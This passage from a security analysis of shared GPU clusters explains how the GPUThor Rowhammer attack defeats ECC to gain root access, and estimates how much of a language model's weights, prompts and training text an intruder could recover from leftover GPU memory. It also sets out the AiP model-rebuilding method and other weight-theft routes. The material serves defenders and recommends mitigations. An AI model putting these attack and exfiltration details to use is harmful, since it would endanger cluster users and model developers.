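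Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) overcame that protection in *GPUThor*. Earlier attacks accessed the important rows and the decoy rows at about the same rate, but the new attack accesses the important rows far more often. This is difficult because the GPU merges repeated requests from the same warp, so the researchers spread the requests over several warps. They also found that the memory's defence acted only about once every 72 refresh intervals, and arranged their accesses to escape it. Together, these changes made the hammering about 6.6 times as intense.

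#### How the attack gets past ECC

The ECC on these cards protects data in groups of 16 bytes. It corrects one wrong bit in a group and detects two. Three wrong bits can look like a single error in a different place, so the hardware flips a fourth bit and continues with corrupted data.

Lin and colleagues hammered four memory banks on an A6000 with ECC enabled and caused 94 double-bit errors and one triple-bit error. The triple-bit error let them take over the host without crashing the GPU.

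The intruder could also use some double-bit errors. The GPU detects such an error and stops all its programs, but this takes about 10 milliseconds, during which the intruder's kernel could still use the changed page table. The researchers gained root access in less than one millisecond, although they assumed that the intruder had already found the address of a specific record in the host's memory through a side channel.

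An input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. The method based on a triple-bit error worked even with the IOMMU on, by reusing a technique from GPUBreach. The method based on double-bit errors worked only with it off, a setting the researchers describe as common on Ubuntu Linux.

The preparation took about four days, but the final attack took less than two minutes. A one-day limit on jobs would make the preparation harder but might not prevent it, because weak cells stay in the same place and the intruder could continue in a later job on the same GPU.

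Exclusive allocation does not stop this attack and may make it easier. The researchers assumed that no one else was using the GPU, because its memory layout is then predictable. A scheduler that gives a job a whole GPU creates this condition.

#### Which GPUs and memory types are vulnerable

The results differed greatly between GPUs. The table gives the number of bit flips per gigabyte with ECC off.

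| Memory type | GPU | Bit flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |
| GDDR6 | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GDDR6 | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GDDR6 | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |
| GDDR6 | RTX 3080 Mobile, A10, L4, L40 and Ada-generation workstation cards | None |
| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 | None |
| HBM2 | A30 | None |

The A10 and the RTX 3080 Mobile belong to the same Ampere generation as the vulnerable cards, so neither the generation nor the memory type is enough to predict the result. Lin and colleagues suggest that the memory chips may have different defences.

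The A6000 is the only card on which the researchers demonstrated that GPUThor gains root access with ECC on, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports this for all four vulnerable models. They had rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that did not let them turn ECC on. This restriction is worrying in itself, since ECC would at least have stopped the earlier, simpler attacks.

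The evidence is more reassuring for large AI clusters, which mostly use GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), such as the A100 and H100. Lin and colleagues flipped no bits in the one HBM card they tested. They argue that ECC on the A100 would not prevent a takeover through triple-bit errors, but this matters only if an attacker can cause such errors there. HBM is not immune in principle, however, as *GPUHammer* cites laboratory tests in which HBM2 chips outside a GPU began to flip bits after about 20,000 row accesses.

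#### What a cluster operator can do

NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August 2026 that, according to The Next Web, advises owners to use ECC and an IOMMU together, monitor memory errors and restrict untrusted programs. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports that the researchers also advise against sharing a GPU between tenants.

Untrusted programs are difficult to restrict on a research cluster, where nearly all users write or modify their own code, so monitoring is more practical. The script that clears a GPU could compare the GPU's error counters before and after each job, so the operator can link a sudden rise to a particular user. An intruder who causes many double-bit errors would also crash the GPU repeatedly, about once an hour in the A6000 tests. But the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors,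 and a triple-bit error does not trigger the repair process that records more serious faults.

NIST warns that, depending on how a cluster is configured, root access on one compute node may give an intruder root access on every system in the cluster. The intruder could then read jobs running on other users' exclusive nodes.

An intruder with root access to a single node could still disable the script that clears data between jobs, or leave behind a program that copies the next user's data. Reloading the node's operating system from a trusted server would remove these changes, but not malicious firmware, which Guo and Tomlinson note can survive a complete reinstallation. The operator therefore has to check the firmware separately.

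## What an intruder could learn about a model's weights

A language model's weights are often the most valuable data a job leaves on a GPU, but they are also among the largest. An intruder who wants to run the model has to collect many gigabytes of weights and put them in the right order, because the model normally needs nearly all of them to produce even one word. By contrast, an intruder can read part of a conversation from a few kilobytes of a leftover prompt.

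Trail of Bits and Pustelnik et al. recovered text from models that anyone could download, and neither team tried to reconstruct a private model. The estimates below of what an intruder could collect are therefore calculated from published sizes rather than measured.

### Fragments from on-chip memory

Consider a model with 70 billion weights that uses two bytes for each:

70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB

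In the LeftoverLocals demonstration, one capture from the Radeon RX 7900 XT held at most 5.5 MB. As a share of this model, that is

5.5 MB ÷ 140,000 MB ≈ 0.004%

The model would not fit on one such card, so the figure only gives a sense of scale. An H100's on-chip local memory totals about 30 MB, which would hold 0.02% of the model.

An intruder can make many captures, so these percentages are less reassuring than they look. If about 2.5 MB of each capture were weights, as Trail of Bits estimated, and every capture contained new ones, the intruder would need 56,000 captures to collect them all. At 100 captures a second, that would take less than ten minutes.

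A model's weights are protected more by the repetition in its computation than by their size. A listener that runs after a matrix multiplication can read only the final tiles, because each new tile overwrites an old one. The model runs the same kernels on the same weights for each token, and GPUs tend to assign thread blocks to compute units in a regular order. The same tiles would probably come last each time, so a thousand captures might all contain the same 2.5 MB.

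Suppose the model has 80 layers with seven large weight matrices in each, and the listener runs once after every multiplication. The different final tiles would add up to

80 × 7 × 2.5 MB = 1.4 GB

or 1% of the model. Listening for longer would add little.

The 1% is not a firm limit. A prompt of a different length might make the software choose another tile size, which would leave different tiles behind. A GPU that interrupts kernels partway through could also expose tiles from the middle of a multiplication. In the worst case for the victim, every capture would contain a random selection of tiles. Each piece of the model would then have a 1 in 56,000 chance of appearing in any one capture, and the number of captures needed to see 99% of the model would be about

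56,000 × ln(100) ≈ 258,000

The intruder would still have to sort the tiles, and nothing in a tile identifies its layer or its position in the matrix.

RAND, a US research organisation, writes in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that it is unclear whether 1% of a model's weights is useful enough to need protection, though this may change. It is more concerned about larger shares. Some models consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. RAND suggests that even 25% of the weights of such a model might give a thief dangerous capabilities.

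### Why the download shortcut fails for private models

In the LeftoverLocals attack by Trail of Bits, the intruder needed only enough fragments of the weights to recognise a public model, and could then download the rest. With a private model, the intruder would have only a small sample of the weights, because there would be no public copy to identify and download.

Private models adapted from public ones are a partial exception. If the developers changed only some layers, the intruder could recognise the unchanged layers and download them. Some developers leave the public model untouched and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the software applies on top. An adapter with 200 million weights would take up 400 MB, about 350 times less than the full model. The intruder would need only those 400 MB to copy all the private weights.

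### Training data structures spread over many GPUs

Global memory can hold far more of a model than on-chip memory can, and during training it holds several numbers for every weight. A common method uses about 16 bytes per weight:

| Contents | Bytes per weight | Total for 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in 16-bit form, for fast arithmetic | 2 | 140 GB |
| Gradients, which indicate how to change each weight | 2 | 140 GB |
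| A more precise 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 280 GB |
| Two running averages that smooth the changes | 8 | 560 GB |
| **Total** | **16** | **1.12 TB** |

If the developers divide this evenly among 1,024 GPUs, each GPU holds

1.12 TB ÷ 1,024 ≈ 1.1 GB

The 16-bit weights take up only about 137 MB of that. An intruder who received one eight-GPU node after the training job ended could find at most 0.8% of the model there, even if nothing had cleared the memory.

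To get all of it, the intruder would have to be the next user on all 128 nodes. If they had a 90% chance on each node, independently of the others, the chance of getting all 128 would be

0.9¹²⁸ ≈ 0.0000014

or about one in 700,000. A single job that requested the same 128 nodes would have a better chance, but few users can request that many, and other jobs may be ahead in the queue. The intruder might also settle for less than the whole model. With 90% of the weights, they could perhaps train replacements for the rest, at a cost that would depend on which parts were missing.

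Many training runs keep several copies of the model, which makes the intruder's task easier. Suppose a run has 16 copies, each spread across eight nodes (64 GPUs). Each eighth of the model is then on 16 of the 128 nodes. An intruder who received nodes at random would need about 20, on average, to have every part. Some users of a big research cluster could get an allocation that large.

The data must also survive until the intruder's program reads it. A health check between jobs may overwrite some of it, and so may the intruder's own program, which needs some GPU memory before it can start copying. Small losses like these would damage a few weights. If the driver or the scheduler's script clears the memory properly, the intruder gets nothing, however many nodes they receive.

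### A complete model on one GPU

A finished model needs much less memory than one in training, because the server that runs it doesn't need gradients or running averages. The 140 GB model fits in the 180 GB of a single B200. Developers can also compress each weight to four bits, which reduces the model to

70 billion × 0.5 bytes = 35 GB

This fits in the 80 GB of memory on an H100. RAND notes that four-bit versions of models perform reasonably well, and advises defenders to assume that a thief would copy only four bits per weight.

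One leftover memory image could then contain the entire model, and the intruder would need to be the next user of one GPU instead of 128 nodes. The weights also don't change after the server loads them, so it leaves the same weights behind no matter when it stops.

Short test jobs create the same risk. Developers may load a finished model hundreds of times to measure its performance, and each job puts another full copy on some GPU. If clearing failed after one job in 1,000, the chance of at least one failure in 500 test jobs would be

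1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

An intruder would still have to be the next user assigned that GPU. But a few hundred small tests of a private model could create a greater risk of complete theft than the large training run before them.

### Rebuilding a model from memory images

Even with all the bytes, an intruder must know which numbers belong to which layer. Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024) solved this problem in *AI Psychiatry* for investigators who have a complete copy of a computer's memory. They had in mind cases such as a self-driving car that crashes after its model has continued to learn on the road. Investigators would need the version in memory because the manufacturer's original file would no longer match it.

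Their tool, AiP, works from two images, one of the computer's main memory and one of the GPU memory belonging to the program:

1. It finds the Python program in main memory, then searches the program's list of objects for one that looks like a neural network.
2. It reads the name and shape of each layer from that object.
3. It finds the record for each layer's tensor (an array of numbers) and follows the address in that record to the GPU image.
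4. It copies the weights from that address and checks that their number matches the layer's shape.
5. It loads the weights into an empty model with the same structure on the investigator's computer.

The researchers tested AiP on five types of model under three versions each of PyTorch and TensorFlow, two AI frameworks. It recovered every weight of all 30 models, and each rebuilt model was exactly as accurate as the original. Recovery took between about one and 11 minutes for PyTorch models and between 17 minutes and six hours for TensorFlow models. The researchers also took ten snapshots of each of two models during training, five minutes apart, and AiP recovered the model from every snapshot.

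This is strong evidence that a complete memory image contains enough to rebuild a model, but a cluster intruder would have access to much less data. The researchers copied all of main memory, which normally requires administrator rights, and used NVIDIA's debugger to copy the GPU memory while the program was still running. The next user on a cluster would find only what was left on the GPU.

The intruder's biggest obstacle is not having the contents of main memory. Oygenblik and colleagues found that the GPU held only raw numbers, one layer after another, with nothing to mark where a tensor began or ended. The names, shapes and addresses were all in main memory, which the operating system zeroes before giving it to another user. The GPU's page tables would also have changed once the program ended, so the intruder might receive the memory in a different order. If the 35 GB model came back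 in shuffled 2 MB pieces, the intruder would have to put 17,500 of them in order.

An intruder may be able to work out how the recovered weights fit together. Developers often publish a model's architecture even when they keep the weights private, and RAND considers the architecture harder to protect because it is small enough for an engineer to remember. An intruder who knew the framework could train a small model of the same design and see how the framework arranged it in memory. Data structures left over from training would also help, since the 16-bit weights are usually rounded versions of the 32-bit ones and the intruder could match the two. The intruder could then test a finished arrangement by running the model, which would produce sensible text only if the arrangement were nearly correct. The AiP experiments did not test any of these methods.

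The models in the tests were also small. The largest had 94.6 million weights, about 1/740 as many as a 70-billion-weight model, and each fitted on one GPU. The researchers found that recovery time did not rise in proportion to the number of weights, but they did not test a model split across several GPUs.

In later work on model recovery, Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues point out that earlier memory tools ignored the program code needed to run a recovered model. Lacking that code would be a serious obstacle if the model had an unusual design. It would matter less for a language model with a standard architecture, because public software can already run such models.

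### Prompts, training text and the model's identity

A user's text is much easier to steal than the model that processes it. A server typically turns a prompt into a list of token numbers, which an intruder can turn back into words if the model's vocabulary is public. At four bytes per token, a 1,000-token prompt takes up only 4 KB, compared with 140 GB for the model. A leftover memory image too damaged to yield a working model could therefore still contain many readable prompts.

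Training text is at risk in the same way, although each GPU holds only the examples it is processing at the time. If a GPU works on four passages of 8,192 tokens each, they take up

4 × 8,192 × 4 bytes ≈ 131 KB

This is around 25,000 words, by RAND's rule of thumb that three words make about four tokens. It is a tiny part of a large model's training data, but it would matter if the text included medical records or newspaper articles that the developers were allowed to use but not share.

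AiP recovered inputs as well as weights, because frameworks store both as tensors. The AiP paper treats this as a way to learn the input format, but for an image model the same memory contains the input image's pixels.

Activations, the intermediate values a model computes from its input, are harder to interpret without the weights. Image models are an exception, because their early activations can look like the original picture.

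A small fragment of weights, or even timing alone, can identify a public model. If a private model matches a public one, an intruder could learn which model its developers started from. The developers might want to hide this from competitors, or from the public model's owner if its licence is restrictive.

### Easier ways to steal weights

RAND lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, based partly on interviews with experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. Its example of a vulnerability in AI software and hardware is LeftoverLocals, a laboratory demonstration rather than a theft, and it says the leaked memory might include weights. RAND also counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cites press reports about Meta and Mistral, but does not connect either case with GPU memory.

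These examples don't rule out the possibility that someone has used leftover memory to steal weights. RAND warns that the public learns of only some attacks, and a GPU keeps no log that would reveal this kind. Still, a thief who wanted a particular model would usually have easier options. The table compares those options with leftover memory for the private 70-billion-weight model. The amounts for leftover memory are estimates and assume that nothing clears the GPU.

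| Route | What the intruder needs | What they could get |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover on-chip memory | A program on the same GPU at the same time | Perhaps 1% of the weights, unlabelled |
| Leftover global memory after training | The next job on about 20 to 128 nodes | Most or all of the weights, unlabelled |
| Leftover global memory after a single-GPU job | The next job on that GPU | All the weights, unlabelled |
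| A checkpoint file | Permission to read the file | All the weights, labelled and ready to load |
| Stolen credentials | The password or key of someone with access | Whatever that person can read |

A checkpoint is a file of the model that developers save during training so that they can resume after a crash. It normally includes the name and shape of every tensor, so a thief would not have to work out which data belongs to which tensor. Sending the 16-bit weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 19 minutes. RAND warns about checkpoints that developers forget after training and temporary copies that researchers never delete. Clearing GPU memory does not remove these files.

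Mistakes with file permissions can expose large amounts of data. In one of RAND's examples, Microsoft made 38 TB of confidential data public in 2023 because an access token covered more files than intended. That is about 270 times the size of the 140 GB model.

Stealing a password can be simpler still. On a cluster, a thief who logged in as one of the model's developers could copy the checkpoint without attacking the GPU. RAND cites a phishing service that cost $400 a month and could get past multifactor authentication, the extra check after a password. RAND recommends hardware security keys, which resist this kind of attack.

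Side channels are generally too slow to carry a whole model. RAND reports that many people consider stealing one this way infeasible, but notes that a side channel could reveal a key that decrypts the weights. Some attackers may not need access to the cluster. RAND cites researchers who extracted one of the weight matrices from several OpenAI models by sending ordinary queries.

RAND's advice largely follows from this comparison. RAND advises developers to keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, let fewer people access the weights and restrict the software that can read them. At the third of its five security levels, which is meant to stop criminal groups and dishonest employees, the machines that store the weights must not be shared with other organisations.

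Exclusive nodes meet only part of RAND's requirement, because other organisations use the same machines before and afterwards. But RAND wrote its levels for the most capable models, and leaves developers and governments to decide which models need that much protection.

### National language models on shared academic machines

Universities and public laboratories in some countries train language models for their national languages on supercomputers that many research groups share. The danger from leftover data depends greatly on whether a project plans to publish its model's weights.

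#### Projects that publish their weights

RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once its weights are public. An intruder who recovered those weights from GPU memory would have a file that anyone could download. A project that releases its weights therefore has little reason to pay for exclusive nodes just to keep the final weights secret.

Clearing GPUs between jobs is worthwhile even for a team that plans to publish its model's weights. The weights are private until the release date, and the team may never publish some versions, such as one from before safety training. The training text may include material that the team cannot legally share. If the team offers the model as a chat service on the same cluster, users' prompts need protection even after the weights are public.

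Publishing a model's weights also makes it more important that nobody alters them. An intruder with a developer's password could replace the official file with a changed version, which other people would download. The project can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file, so users can check their copy. The hash should be on a separate system, or the same intruder could replace both.

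#### Projects that keep their weights private

A project might keep its weights private because of licences on the training text, commercial plans or concern about misuse. During the main training run, the file system probably puts them at greater risk than the GPUs do. Checkpoints may stay for months on storage shared with hundreds of other users, and one wrong permission setting could expose a complete model. The project should first restrict access to the checkpoints, require hardware security keys and delete checkpoints it no longer needs.

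The project's small jobs need the most attention on the GPU side. Tests, demonstrations and chat services can put the whole model on one GPU, often in the part of the cluster where many users run short jobs and each GPU passes from one user to another several times a day. The project could ask the operator to reserve a few nodes for all work with the finished model. The operator would then need to clear those nodes only when the reservation ended, and could run a canary test on each GPU before returning it to other users.

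If the cluster cannot reserve nodes, the project can still ask for whole GPUs and for proof that the operator clears global memory after every job, including jobs that crash. It should avoid sharing an unpartitioned GPU, where another user could collect weight fragments and prompts during the job.
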